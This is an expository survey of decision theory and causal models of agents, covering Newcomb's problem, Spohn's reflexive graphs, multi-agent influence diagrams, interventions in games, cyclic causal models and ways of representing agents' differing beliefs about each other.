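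The principle also leaves out predictors who forecast what people will actually do and then tell them. For example, an economist may publish a forecast of what firms will do, knowing that the firms will read it. Some firms may react in ways that make the forecast true, and others in ways that make it false. The question of how firms would respond to one particular forecast has an answer, but the economist set out to predict what they will actually do.

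### Which theory should a population follow?

Applying updateless CDT requires knowing the effect of setting a person's decision rule. MacDermott and colleagues suggest one could learn this by randomly assigning people rules instead of acts. Sjölander considers a similar intervention on a whole population. He imagines a policymaker who can get everyone to follow one decision theory, for instance through education, and wants to know which theory would leave people best off.

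In Sjölander's graph for Newcomb's problem, a person's act is influenced by the theory she follows (T), her subjective model of the situation (M), and everything else that the predictor uses, such as her age, sex and education (G). T and G also influence the prediction (P). The arrow T → P belongs in the graph if the predictor picks up signs of how she thinks, perhaps from her eye movements, body language or neural activity. The arrow is absent if the predictor uses only her age and education.

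Sjölander's proof that CDT does at least as well as EDT required that a theory affect people's welfare only through their acts. The arrow T → P breaks this condition, so he compares the theories directly. Let x be the small sum and z the large one. Suppose that the proof's other condition, correct models, still holds. If everyone follows CDT, everyone takes both boxes. If everyone follows EDT, everyone takes one, provided that the predictor's record is good enough. Let c and e be the chances that the predictor forecasts two-boxing in the CDT population and in the EDT population. The average payoffs are

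CDT: x + z × (1 − c)

EDT: z × (1 − e)

CDT does better when c − e, the amount by which following CDT raises the chance of a two-boxing forecast, is less than x/z. This threshold is 0.001 when x is $1,000 and z is $1,000,000. With those amounts, the CDT population gets $1,000 more per agent if following CDT doesn't change the chance of a two-boxing forecast, but $9,000 less if it raises that chance by one percentage point.

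EDT agents apply the same threshold to a different quantity. They take one box if, in the records, the probability of a two-boxing forecast was more than 0.001 higher for two-boxers than for one-boxers. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the difference is 0.98. But this correlation in the existing population may not hold after the policymaker intervenes. Suppose the predictor uses only people's schooling, which correlates closely with how they decide. Its record could be excellent, but if the policymaker then converts everyone to EDT without changing their schooling, the predictor will keep making the same forecasts, and many of them will be wrong. Part of the dispute about Newcomb's problem may therefore arise because the story gives the predictor's success rate but doesn't explain how it makes its predictions.

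Two features of the result limit what it shows about decision theories themselves. Sjölander assumes that if two theories lead everyone to the same act, the predictor is equally likely to forecast two-boxing under either. He is therefore comparing one-boxing and two-boxing populations, and any theory that made everyone take one box would tie with EDT, whatever its reasons. He also shows that a theory that tells people to randomise can do better than both one-boxing and two-boxing. For example, if the predictor always forecasts the likelier act, someone who takes both boxes 49% of the time would always find the million and would average $1,000,490.

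The agents in this model act independently, and Sjölander leaves interaction between them to future research. His graph covers many people who each face a predictor, but not two people who try to predict each other.

### Decisions that cause predictions

Unlike a policymaker, the player usually cannot act before the predictions are made. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Wolfgang Spohn (2012) argues that she should still take one box. He had defended two-boxing since the 1970s, and he still accepts CDT, but he claims that CDT itself recommends one box once the graph includes the causes of the player's own act.

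Causal decision theorists normally draw the act with no arrows into it. Spohn adds a variable S for the state of being decided, a complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. The agent then carries out the intention through the act D, perhaps much later. He calls a graph with such a variable reflexive, because the agent who uses it is reflecting on her own decision.

His clearest case is the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin will make you ill for a few hours but do no lasting harm. The payment depends only on a brain scan that reads your intention at midnight. By noon you will have no reason to drink, and you can foresee this now, so it seems you cannot form the intention.

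Spohn answers that if you make up your mind before midnight, S causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. Deciding to drink brings $10,000 and some hours of illness, while deciding not to brings neither, so CDT recommends deciding to drink. He takes being decided to include refusing to reconsider, so you drink at noon.

Spohn draws Newcomb's problem in the same way, with arrows from S to the act and from S to the prediction. Ellery Eells, who used self-knowledge to argue for two-boxing, had used a different graph, in which some unknown earlier factor causes both the prediction and the player's state. Spohn accepts Eells's conclusion for that graph. He illustrates the difference with two stories about smoking. If a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke, a person with the desire may as well smoke. But if the desire itself caused cancer, by some route other than smoking,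 it would be better not to have the desire, and so not to smoke.

To get back to an ordinary graph, Spohn removes S. Its two effects remain correlated, so the smaller graph needs an arrow between them. Under his general rule for removing a common cause, the arrow would run from the earlier effect to the later one, here from the prediction to the act. Treating the act as a free choice would then delete the arrow, and CDT would recommend two boxes. Spohn therefore makes an exception for decisions, where the new arrow always runs from the act to the other effect, even backwards in time. He calls it a "shadow arrow" because it stands for the removed common cause, not backward causation.

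A two-boxer can object that this exception alone produces the result, since both sides already accepted the common cause and disagreed only about whether to cut the link. Spohn keeps the link on the grounds that the order in which the two effects occur makes no difference to the causal structure. That is a good reason if choosing the act and being in state S are the same choice, but they are not the same if the player can still change her mind after the prediction.

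*Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also concludes in favor of one-boxing, but it adds non-causal knowledge to an ordinary causal model instead of using reflexive graphs.

### Two players and an apparent loop

Spohn had earlier used reflexive graphs to defend cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. His players, Ann and Bob, have the same payoffs as the two identical agents described above: 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player. In a Nash equilibrium their choices are independent, so each does better by defecting. *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (Spohn 2003) allows their choices to be correlated. A dependency equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over both players' acts in which every act a player might take has the highest expected utility for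 that player, given that the player takes it.

The following probabilities form one:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| **Ann defects** | 0.125 | 0.375 |

If Ann cooperates, Bob cooperates with probability 0.75, so she expects 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. If she defects, he cooperates with probability 0.25, so she expects 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5. Neither act is better for her, and the same is true for Bob.

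This distribution belongs to a family in which each player cooperates with overall probability k and has an expected payoff of 1 + k. The family ranges from both players always defecting, when k is 0, to both always cooperating and getting 2, when k is 1. Defection has probability zero when k is 1, so Spohn calculates its expected payoff as a limit, using distributions in which defection still has a small probability. Every Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium, so the concept permits cooperation without ruling out defection. Spohn prefers mutual cooperation because no other dependency equilibrium of this game is better for either player.

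These calculations seem to need a causal loop, because Ann and Bob each treat the other's act as depending on their own. Spohn attributes the loop to an omitted variable. Deleting a common cause from any graph can leave an arrow between two things that do not affect each other. If we restore the players' states of decision, no arrow runs between their acts.

Spohn's graph for the two players has a double-headed arrow between their states of decision. He reads the arrow as influence that passes back and forth over time. That fits people who have been dealing with each other and sizing each other up, but the prisoners in the usual story sit in separate cells and cannot communicate. Spohn says that one may delete the arrow for them, in which case both should defect. He also says that they should see their states as entangled even without communication, but it is unclear what could then carry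 the influence. For these prisoners, he has moved the loop from their acts to their states of mind without explaining it.

### Can a player choose her disposition?

The obvious objection to all these proposals is that a person standing before the boxes chooses an act. She cannot choose the disposition that the predictor examined yesterday, because it is already in the past.

A causalist can express this in the mechanised graph by splitting the rule variable in two. R₁ is the rule the agent had when the predictor examined her, and R₂ is the rule she acts on today. R₁ influences both the prediction and R₂, and R₂ influences her act. Setting R₂ has no effect on the prediction, so if updateless CDT compares values of R₂, it recommends taking both boxes. The original graph supports one-boxing only because a single variable, D̃, represents both rules, which assumes that her rule cannot change between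 the examination and the act. That assumption is reasonable for a computer program that nobody edits, but it is the point in dispute for someone who is still making up her mind.

Updateless EDT still works when yesterday's decision rule is separated from today's, because today's rule is evidence of yesterday's. A player who finds herself converted to one-boxing can therefore take this as a sign that the predictor expected it. But this treats her choice as evidence about the past, a kind of reasoning the causalist rejected from the start. The argument that she should act as she would have bound herself to act has a similar problem. Agents who reliably do this get rich because the predictor can tell what they are like, but a lifelong two-boxer has no causal reason to start today, since switching would cost her $1,000 and could not fill the box.

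The objection does not apply to Sjölander's result, because his policymaker can change how people decide before the predictor examines them. For the same reason, the result does not directly show what the player should choose. The recommendation to the policymaker is itself causal, since it ranks theories by the effects of imposing them. A policymaker who followed CDT would teach people EDT whenever the predictor was sensitive enough to the difference, and could still take both boxes when she was the player.

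Spohn tries to answer the objection. He grants that people sometimes decide twice about the same act, but says that an agent cannot plan to do so. If she expects to decide again later, she has not decided now. From her point of view there is only one decision, and the split between R₁ and R₂ is an outsider's description. In a dialogue in his 2003 paper, a sceptic insists that the person with the toxin in front of him can decide anew, and the reply is "Yes, I can, but I shouldn't."

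This is plausible for the toxin, because the offer arrives before the scan and leaves the agent time to decide. A player of Newcomb's problem may never have thought about it until she sees the boxes. Spohn suggests that she could then discover that she was committed to one-boxing all along, much as someone can believe that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered the matter. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. Discovering a commitment is different from choosing one, and the discovery doesn't help a player who finds that she has always been a two-boxer. The account also assumes that the predictor expects a rational person to take one box. A predictor that had learned about rationality from causal decision theorists would become more confident that she would take both boxes the more rational she seemed.

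Spohn finds the Prisoner's Dilemma harder still. Someone who abandons a decision to drink the toxin undermines a commitment to himself, and he loses the money if the scanner could predict this. A prisoner who abandons a decision to cooperate seems to harm only the other prisoner, and gains by it. In the dialogue, Spohn calls this the hardest question of all. He answers by asking why two people could not have a joint commitment that it would be irrational for either to break, and he falls back on the claim that cooperation is one rational option among others. With a single player, a graph can avoid a loop by letting the predictor respond to her decision rule. But if Ann and Bob each choose a rule based on the other's, the graph has a loop again, now between their rules.

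## What happens to the graph when each agent responds to the other?

Almost every game contains a loop between the agents' policies, because in a Nash equilibrium each policy is a best response to the others. This causes difficulties when someone uses the game as a causal model to predict the effect of an intervention. The prediction depends on which agents learn of the intervention, and even when that is specified, there may be several answers.

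### Events in order, rules in a loop

The umbrella game became a multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) once the passer-by had his own decision and utility variables. Koller and Milch (2001) introduced MAIDs in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* as a compact way to represent and solve games. A MAID has no cycles, each decision and utility variable belongs to one agent, and no arrow leaves a utility variable. Once every decision has a decision rule, the MAID becomes an ordinary probabilistic graph from which one can calculate each agent's expected utility.

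In the main example, Alice is thinking of building a patio, which would be worth more to her with an ocean view. A tree in her neighbour Bob's yard blocks the view, so she considers poisoning it. Bob can't tell whether she has poisoned it, but he can see whether the tree looks sick, and he can pay for a tree doctor. Alice sees whether the doctor comes and then decides whether to build. All the arrows in the graph run forward in time.

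To decide whether to poison the tree, Alice needs to know how likely Bob is to call a doctor if it gets sick, which depends on his decision rule. In Koller and Milch's terms, her decision strategically relies on his, or equivalently, his is strategically relevant to hers. Bob's decision doesn't rely on Alice's decision about the poison, because he can see the tree, and given its present health, its chance of surviving is the same whether or not she poisoned it. So we can find Bob's best rule first, then use it to find Alice's best rule for the patio, and then her best rule for the poison.

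The diagram alone is enough to determine relevance. To test whether decision D relies on decision D′, we add an imaginary parent to D′ that represents its decision rule. We assume that the agent who makes D knows her own act and everything she observes beforehand. If learning the imaginary parent's value could still change the payoff she expects from that act, D relies on D′. This test finds every decision that could matter for some choice of probabilities and payoffs, though in a particular game those values may cancel the effect.

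A relevance graph has decisions as its nodes and an arrow wherever one decision relies on another. Unlike the graph of events, it can contain cycles. If two agents move at the same time and each one's payoff depends on both moves, each decision relies on the other. A cycle can also appear when one agent moves first and the other watches. In one card game, the first player looks at a card and decides whether to bet, and the second player sees the bet but not the card. The first player needs to know how the second responds to bets. The second needs to know the first player's rule, because a bet is evidence of a high card if the first player bets only on high cards, but not if the first player always bets. Spreading the variables out over time doesn't remove this cycle, because the moves already happen one after the other.

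Cycles are manageable for someone who only wants to solve the game, because they show which decisions have to be solved together and which can be solved separately, in order. Koller and Milch consider landowners along a new road who each decide what to build, with payoffs that depend on the neighbouring plots. The cycles link only plots that face each other, so their algorithm solves one pair at a time, starting with the last pair that the road reaches. It solved a road with 34 plots in about an hour and 21 minutes, although the game tree has 3⁶⁸ end points.

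### Degrees and job offers

Hammond and colleagues turn MAIDs into causal models by requiring the arrows to represent causal influence whatever rules the agents adopt. Their running example is a job-market game that goes back to the economist Michael Spence. A worker is hard-working or lazy, with equal probability. She knows which she is and decides whether to go to university. A firm sees whether she went but not her temperament, and decides whether to offer her a job. The job adds 5 to her payoff, and university subtracts 1 if she is hard-working and 2 if she is lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away.

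Call the worker's temperament T, her decision about university G and the firm's decision J. Given a decision rule for each side, the probabilities factorise in the usual way:

Pr(T, G, J) = Pr(T) × Pr(G | T) × Pr(J | G)

There is no cycle among these events. But the worker's best rule depends on how the firm treats people with and without degrees, and the firm's best rule depends on which workers get degrees. The game has three kinds of equilibrium:

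| Equilibrium | Worker's rule | Firm's rule for graduates | Firm's rule for non-graduates | Worker's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No university | Never go | Hire with any probability q | Always hire | 5 |
| Mixed | If lazy, never go; if hard-working, go half the time | Always hire | Hire with probability 0.8 | 4 |
| University | Always go | Always hire | Hire with any probability up to 0.6 | 3.5 |

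In the mixed equilibrium, each side's probabilities keep the other willing to randomise. A hard-working person gets 5 − 1 = 4 by going to university and 0.8 × 5 = 4 by staying away, so she is indifferent. A lazy person would get 3 by going and 4 by staying away, so lazy people stay away, and one in three non-graduates is hard-working. Hiring a non-graduate brings the firm an average of ⅓ × 3 − ⅔ × 2 = −⅓, and turning one away also brings −⅓, so the firm is indifferent too. If hard-working people went to university more often, the firm would stop hiring non-graduates, and then everyone would want to go.

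Hammond and colleagues add a mechanism for every variable, as MacDermott and colleagues do for a single agent facing a predictor. The worker's rule is G̃ and the firm's rule is J̃. The mechanism of temperament, T̃, is the share of hard-working people in the population. It has arrows to both rules because it affects what is best for each side. G̃ and J̃ also have arrows to each other, which form the cycle. A chance variable's mechanism is given, but a decision's mechanism has a "rationality relation", which lists the rules an agent might choose given the other mechanisms. Here it lists the best responses, so the equilibria are the combinations of rules that satisfy both sides' relations. An analyst could instead use a relation for agents who accept any rule that is good enough.

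### Secret and announced interventions

Suppose the government sends everyone to university, whatever their temperament, and the firm doesn't find out. The firm keeps its old rule, so this is an ordinary intervention on the graph of events, do(G = university). In the mixed and university equilibria, the firm hires every graduate, and the worker gets an average of 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. In the no-university equilibrium, the firm had never met a graduate, so its rule for graduates could be anything. If it hires them with probability q, the worker gets an average of 5q − 1.5, which ranges from −1.5 to 3.5.

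Now suppose the government announces the policy before the firm chooses its rule. Half of all graduates will be hard-working, so hiring a graduate brings the firm an average of 0.5 and turning one away brings −0.5. The firm hires them all, and the worker gets exactly 3.5.

A lottery that sends half of all workers to university, regardless of temperament, shows the same contrast. Hammond and colleagues work out the results for the secret version of the first policy and the announced version of the lottery. The results for the other two versions follow from the same payoffs.

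| Policy | Worker's average payoff if the firm doesn't know | If the firm knows |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone goes to university | −1.5 to 3.5 | 3.5 |
| A lottery sends half | 1.75 to 4.25 | 4.25 |

A secret intervention is called post-policy, and an announced one is called pre-policy. The terms refer to whether agents know of the change when they choose their rules, not to when the change happens.

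The lottery shows how an announced intervention breaks modularity. Suppose the mixed equilibrium was in place. If the lottery is secret, the firm keeps turning away one in five non-graduates because it believes most of them are lazy, and the worker gets 3.75. If the firm knows about the lottery, a missing degree is no longer a bad sign, so the firm hires everyone and the worker gets 4.25. The government intervened only on the worker's mechanism, but the firm's mechanism changed too. The passer-by who took a high price as a sign of a sturdy umbrella reacted to the council's announcement in the same way.

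The mechanised graph restores modularity at a higher level. The firm's rule changes when the worker's rule does, but the firm still chooses its rule as a best response. An announced lottery is then an intervention on G̃, which removes the arrows into G̃ and leaves the firm's rationality relation unchanged. The do-operator works again if the firm keeps choosing its rule in the same way after the announcement.

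Intervening on a rule also differs from observing it. No equilibrium of the original game has workers going to university by lottery, so nobody could observe that rule among agents who play best responses. What to expect after observing it is therefore undefined, although imposing it has a well-defined effect.

The arrows between the rules may not be causal at all, because the worker's rule has no direct effect on the firm's. The firm responds to what it believes about her rule, so it wouldn't respond if she changed the rule in secret. The graph has no variable for the news that connects the two rules. Hammond and colleagues work around this by treating secret changes as interventions on acts and announced changes as interventions on rules. This is enough as long as either everyone hears the news or nobody does.

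### When only some agents know

In *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) allow each agent to know about some changes and not others. For example, the worker may have another job offer that the firm hasn't heard of, while the firm has new hiring targets that it keeps from her. They build every intervention out of four operations: fixing a variable, fixing a mechanism, adding a variable and removing one. They prove that an analyst can always order these operations so that each agent's view of the game appears at some step. At that step the analyst works out the agent's policy, fixes it, and then continues with the changes that the agent doesn't see. The two extremes are secret interventions, where the analyst fixes an agent's policy before the first change, and announced ones, where the analyst fixes it after the last.

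The operations can also remove a loop. If the firm can no longer see who has a degree, its best rule stops depending on the worker's rule. With the payoffs above, the only equilibrium is that the firm hires everyone and nobody goes to university, which gives the worker a payoff of 5.

Commitment is an intervention that an agent makes on her own rule, and it usually works only if others know about it. Mishra and colleagues give an example with a leader and a follower, in which one of the leader's two actions gives her a higher payoff than the other, whatever the follower does. In the only equilibrium, the leader gets 2. If she commits to the other action and the follower knows this, the follower's best reply changes and the leader gets 3. A follower who didn't know would keep her old reply, and the leader would get less than 2.

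Changing a game can have odd results when only one agent knows about the change. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Mishra and colleagues use, two prisoners, Alice and Bob, each serve one year if both cooperate and two years if both defect. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves five years. A designer who wants to maximise their total time in prison tells Alice that both will now go free if both cooperate, and tells Bob nothing. Alice now sees two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, while Bob sees only mutual defection. If Alice chooses between cooperating and defecting at random and Bob defects, they serve an average of 4.5 years in total, instead of 4 years without the offer.

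Alice's reasoning is doubtful. If Bob cooperates, she goes free whatever she does, and if he defects, she serves five years by cooperating and two by defecting. Cooperating is never better for her, and it is equally good only if Bob is certain to cooperate. She could expect that only if she thought he had heard the offer too. The method tracks which changes each agent knows about, but not what that agent thinks the others know. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward point out in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* that MAIDs in general cannot represent agents who hold different beliefs about the game or about each other's beliefs.

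### Equations with no solution, or with two

Causal models with feedback are common in economics and biology, so it is natural to ask whether the loop between rules needs any special treatment. Sometimes it doesn't. Suppose that two firms sell the same product at no cost, and that the price is 12 minus their total output. Each firm's best output is half of what is left after subtracting the other's output from 12:

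X = (12 − Y)/2 and Y = (12 − X)/2

These equations have one solution, with both outputs at 4. If a regulator openly sets X to 6, we replace the first equation with X = 6, and the second gives Y = 3. Pearl's surgery works as it does in an acyclic model, provided the second firm knows about the order.

Other games are less cooperative. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Let A and B be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The best responses are

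A = B and B = 1 − A

No pair of values satisfies both equations. The player in Transparent Newcomb who always does the opposite of the forecast produces the same contradiction. If both players want the coins to match, the equations become

A = B and B = A

There are now two solutions, both heads and both tails.

Adding time, so that each player responds to the other's previous move, removes the contradiction but changes the game. In matching pennies, if both players start with tails, the pairs (A, B) go from (0, 0) to (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 0) and back to (0, 0), and the cycle repeats forever. If both players want to match but start with different sides showing, they both switch every round and never match. Each graph is acyclic and has one definite outcome, but it describes players who react to the last round without thinking ahead.

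Game theorists let the players randomise. In matching pennies, if either player shows heads with probability ½, the other does equally well with heads, tails or any mixture. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to show heads with probability ½, and it is the only one. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. (Reflective oracles, which allow programs to predict one another, avoid contradictions in a similar way.) In a MAID, where agents randomise separately at each decision, Hammond and colleagues show that an equilibrium exists if every agent has sufficient recall, meaning that the relevance graph of the agent's own decisions has no cycle. An agent who forgets too much can have such a cycle.

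Randomising causes a problem for the causal model, because a structural equation has to give one value for each combination of its parents' values. When the opponent tosses a fair coin, every probability of showing heads is a best response. An equation that picks one of them will miss the equilibrium unless it picks ½. White and Chalak (2009), in *Settable Systems*, call this an "awkward reversal", because the modeller has to know the solution before writing the equations meant to produce it. Rationality relations avoid this problem by listing all the best responses.

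### More than one answer

Randomising guarantees that a solution exists, but it can also add solutions. White and Chalak discuss a standard example, the battle of the sexes. Ralph, who prefers boxing, and Alice, who prefers opera, each choose between a boxing match and an opera. Each gets 2 for being together at their own favourite, 1 for being together at the other event and 0 for being apart. Without randomising, there are two equilibria, both at boxing and both at the opera. In a third, Ralph chooses boxing with probability 2/3 and Alice with probability 1/3, so they meet only 4/9 of the time.

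Now suppose that the boxing club improves its shows, and both of them know that Ralph would value an evening there with Alice at 3 instead of 2. The chance that Alice goes to boxing was 0, 1/3 or 1, depending on the equilibrium, and is now 0, 1/4 or 1. It falls in the mixed equilibrium because Alice's probabilities have to keep Ralph indifferent, and he now needs less chance of meeting her at boxing to be willing to go there. Ralph's own probability stays at 2/3, since Alice's payoffs haven't changed. So the payoffs don't determine whether the change in Ralph's tastes has no effect, changes only Alice's behaviour, or moves both of them from one event to the other by making them switch equilibria.

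Hammond and colleagues therefore define the answer to a causal question as a set, with one value for each equilibrium. An analyst can report the highest and lowest values, check whether a claim holds in every equilibrium, or assign probabilities to the equilibria if there is some basis for them. The set can be informative. For example, the announced lottery in the job market gives a single value, and announcing that Ralph will be at the boxing match would leave Alice with only one best reply. But if the values for a probability range from 0 to 1, the range doesn't narrow down the answer.

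The same problem affects observation. If we see a worker at university, we can exclude the no-university equilibrium, and her expected payoff is then 4 or 3.5. We may therefore be able to infer from one job market's data which equilibrium that market was in. After an announced change, though, there is a new set of equilibria, and we may not be able to infer from the old data which one the agents will reach.

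### Responses, settings and starting points

Pearl's formal definition of a causal model excludes many of these games. It requires the equations to have exactly one solution for every value of the background variables, because otherwise there is no single value that a variable would take after an intervention. White and Chalak point out that if the players don't randomise, matching pennies fails this requirement because it has no solution, and the battle of the sexes fails because it has two. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern's more general definition drops the requirement, but then there is no function that gives each variable's response to an intervention.

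In White and Chalak's alternative, settable systems, every variable has two roles. Its response is the value that its own mechanism produces, and its setting is the value that other variables take as given. With a star for responses, matching pennies becomes

A* = B and B* = 1 − A

There are now four quantities, so the contradiction is gone. Each equation describes how one player would respond to any move by the other.

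The modeller must also choose which variables respond together. If each player responds alone, the system is well defined for both games and shows how Ralph would respond to Alice's choice. If the players respond jointly, their responses must form an equilibrium. Matching pennies without randomising has no equilibrium, so it has no valid system. The battle of the sexes has more than one, so the modeller must supply a rule for selecting among them. White and Chalak note that some games have a natural convention, such as choosing the equilibrium that pays everyone more, but they find none for Ralph and Alice. Settable systems therefore give a clear meaning to "how would she respond?" in games that Pearl's definition excludes, but predicting what will actually happen requires a selection rule from outside the system.

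Research on cyclic causal models in general reaches a similar conclusion. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers et al., 2021) shows that such models may have no solution or may not determine a single set of probabilities, and that the usual Markov condition can fail. It also identifies a well-behaved class, called simple models, in which the equations for any group of variables have exactly one solution given the values of all the other variables. The model of the two firms choosing their outputs meets this condition, but the models of matching pennies and the coordination game do not.

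*Beyond Structural Causal Models* (Blom, Bongers and Mooij, 2019) goes further and shows that for some systems that settle into equilibrium, no structural causal model is right under every intervention. One example is a pair of water tanks of the same size, connected at the bottom by an open pipe. If someone uses a tap and a drain to hold one tank at a chosen level, the other settles at the same level. The only equations that predict this whichever tank is held are X = Y and Y = X, where X and Y are the water levels. These are also the equations of the coordination game. Left alone, however, the tanks settle at the average of their starting levels, while the equations allow any common level. A rule that the total amount of water stays the same would pick out the average, but that rule stops being true when someone opens the tap.

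Blom and colleagues propose causal constraints models, in which each equation comes with a list of the interventions under which it holds. In such a model, the rule about the total would apply only while nobody interferes with either tank. In some coordination games, past behavior plays a role similar to the starting water level. Drivers in a country keep to the left or the right because other drivers already do, and someone who knew the history could predict which.

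If Ralph and Alice have no such history and cannot talk, Ralph may expect the boxing equilibrium and Alice the opera equilibrium. Each then makes the best response to what they expect of the other, and they spend the evening apart. That outcome is not a pure-strategy equilibrium (one without randomising), because in equilibrium each player's expectation about the other is correct. The arrows between their rules don't explain how either of them could come to expect correctly.

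## What if the agents have different models of the situation and of each other?

Ralph and Alice agree on which game they are playing. Each knows what the other likes, and their only mistakes are in predicting what the other will do. But people often disagree about the game itself, including what is likely, what the others want and what the others know. A MAID can't show such a disagreement because it contains only one set of variables, probabilities and payoffs, and treats them as common knowledge, which means that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

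### Types and the common prior

If we add variables for the agents' beliefs to a causal graph, we may need infinitely many. Suppose Alice isn't sure whether Ralph wants to meet her or avoid her. We add a variable for her belief about this. But Ralph's best choice depends on what he thinks she believes, so we need a variable for that too, then one for her belief about his belief, and so on without end. Game theorists call this sequence of beliefs a belief hierarchy.

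In 1967 the economist John Harsanyi found a way to fold the whole hierarchy into one variable per agent, the agent's type. A type contains everything private to the agent, including what the agent wants and what it believes about the other agents' types. Chance draws all the types at the start from a distribution that everyone knows, the common prior, and each agent then learns only its own. For example, Ralph and Alice might each be keen to meet or reluctant, with these probabilities:

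| | Alice is keen | Alice is reluctant |
|---|---|---|
| **Ralph is keen** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Ralph is reluctant** | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If Ralph is keen, he assigns probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 to Alice being keen. A keen Alice assigns 0.8 to Ralph being keen, and a reluctant Alice assigns 0.2. He therefore expects her to assign probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 to his being keen. We could calculate beliefs about beliefs to any level using only the four numbers in the table. The graph also stays acyclic, because the types are chance variables and each agent observes its own type before deciding.

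The drawback is that everyone's beliefs must come from the same distribution. Gal and Pfeffer (2014) point out in *Networks of Influence Diagrams* that agents with a common prior can hold different beliefs only if they have observed different things. So the method can represent a buyer who hasn't seen the seller's stock, but not two people who have read the same reports and come to different conclusions.

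### Diagrams that contain other diagrams

Another approach uses a separate diagram for each agent's view of the situation. *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions* (2013) describes the basic step, which is to solve an influence diagram for another agent and then insert the resulting decision rule into one's own graph as an ordinary chance variable.

Gal and Pfeffer build networks in this way. Each node, which they call a block, is a complete MAID. Inside a block, a special chance variable gives the probabilities one agent assigns to the blocks another agent might be using to make a decision. In one of their examples, two baseball managers decide at the same time. The batting manager can send a runner to steal a base. The pitching manager can call a pitch-out, a throw that makes the runner easier to catch but otherwise helps the batting team. The pitching manager believes the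 runner is slow, but he thinks there is an 80% chance that the batting manager believes the runner is fast.

Two blocks represent this, identical except for the runner's speed. In the solution, the pitching manager expects his rival to send the runner, but he doesn't call a pitch-out because his team would catch a slow runner 60% of the time without one. The batting manager also knows that the runner is slow, however, and keeps him where he is. The pitching manager is therefore acting on a belief that is false in the model, which the original MAID could not represent.

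Blocks can also refer to each other in a circle, as in "I believe that you believe that I believe". Gal and Pfeffer prove that one can still convert any network into a single acyclic MAID. The conversion creates separate variables for each agent's opinion about a decision and for the best response itself. The decision rules then depend on each other in a circle, and the analyst has to find an equilibrium among them, as before.

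Foxabbott and colleagues write that these networks assume a common prior, while Gal and Pfeffer present them as a way to relax that assumption. The conversion to a MAID suggests how both could be right. The final MAID has one distribution over all its variables, but it includes the runner's speed twice, once as slow and once as fast, so the managers don't have to agree about the runner.

Gal and Pfeffer tested a network on rock-paper-scissors. Suppose past play suggests that the opponent will choose rock. A simple opponent does choose rock, so paper wins. An opponent who expects paper will choose scissors, so rock wins. An opponent who expects that rock will choose paper, so scissors wins. Their program kept probabilities for these three kinds of opponent, revised them after every round and played the best reply. It beat all ten leading programs from an earlier competition, playing ten matches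 of 3,000 rounds against each. Gal and Pfeffer had weakened the opponents somewhat: they stopped one from switching to random play when it was losing, and they limited all of them to the last 100 rounds of history, though their own program used only four.

Interactive influence diagrams model a decision from one agent's point of view instead of searching for an equilibrium. As Zeng and Doshi (2014) explain in *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams*, the agent's diagram has a "model node" whose values are candidate models of the other agent, each with a probability. The agent solves every candidate to predict the other agent's act, averages the predictions and chooses its own best response. A candidate may contain its own model node, but each candidate is one level below the diagram that contains it. A level 0 candidate is an ordinary influence diagram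 or just a probability for each act.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) gives a case where a model node would be useful. Two mice are looking for the same cheese, and the first sees the second walk away from it. The second mouse may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell, and the first mouse's best response depends on which. The model node would list both possibilities.

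The approach in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) assumes that no agent can directly change or observe another agent's model. So an agent can affect what another believes only by changing something the other can observe.

The number of candidate models can grow very quickly. In Zeng and Doshi's main example, two agents listen at a pair of doors, one of which hides a tiger. Each time an agent listens, it hears a growl from the left or the right, along with a creak from the left door, a creak from the right door, or no creak, which makes six possible observations. One candidate model of the other agent can therefore become six after one round of listening, 36 after two and 216 after three. They slow this growth by merging models that lead to the same behaviour.

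### A set of subjective games

Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward's incomplete-information MAIDs (II-MAIDs) drop the common prior. An II-MAID consists of a set of agents, a set of subjective MAIDs, and S*, the subjective MAID in that set that describes the actual situation.

Each subjective MAID S consists of an ordinary MAID, with its variables, probabilities and payoffs, and a probability distribution for each agent i over the whole set of subjective MAIDs. Pᵢ(S′ | S) is the probability that agent i gives to S′ when S is the actual situation. Since S′ also specifies everyone's beliefs, a small set can generate an endless hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs. To find what Ralph thinks Alice thinks, we look up the situations he considers possible and then her beliefs in each.

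The beliefs must satisfy a coherence condition:

Pᵢ({S′ : Pᵢ(· | S′) = Pᵢ(· | S)} | S) = 1

An agent assigns all its probability to situations in which it has its actual beliefs. An ordinary MAID is the special case in which every agent is certain of S*.

An agent can't tell which subjective MAID is the real one, so its policy can't depend on that. The policy also has to cover situations the agent considers impossible, in case one turns out to be real.

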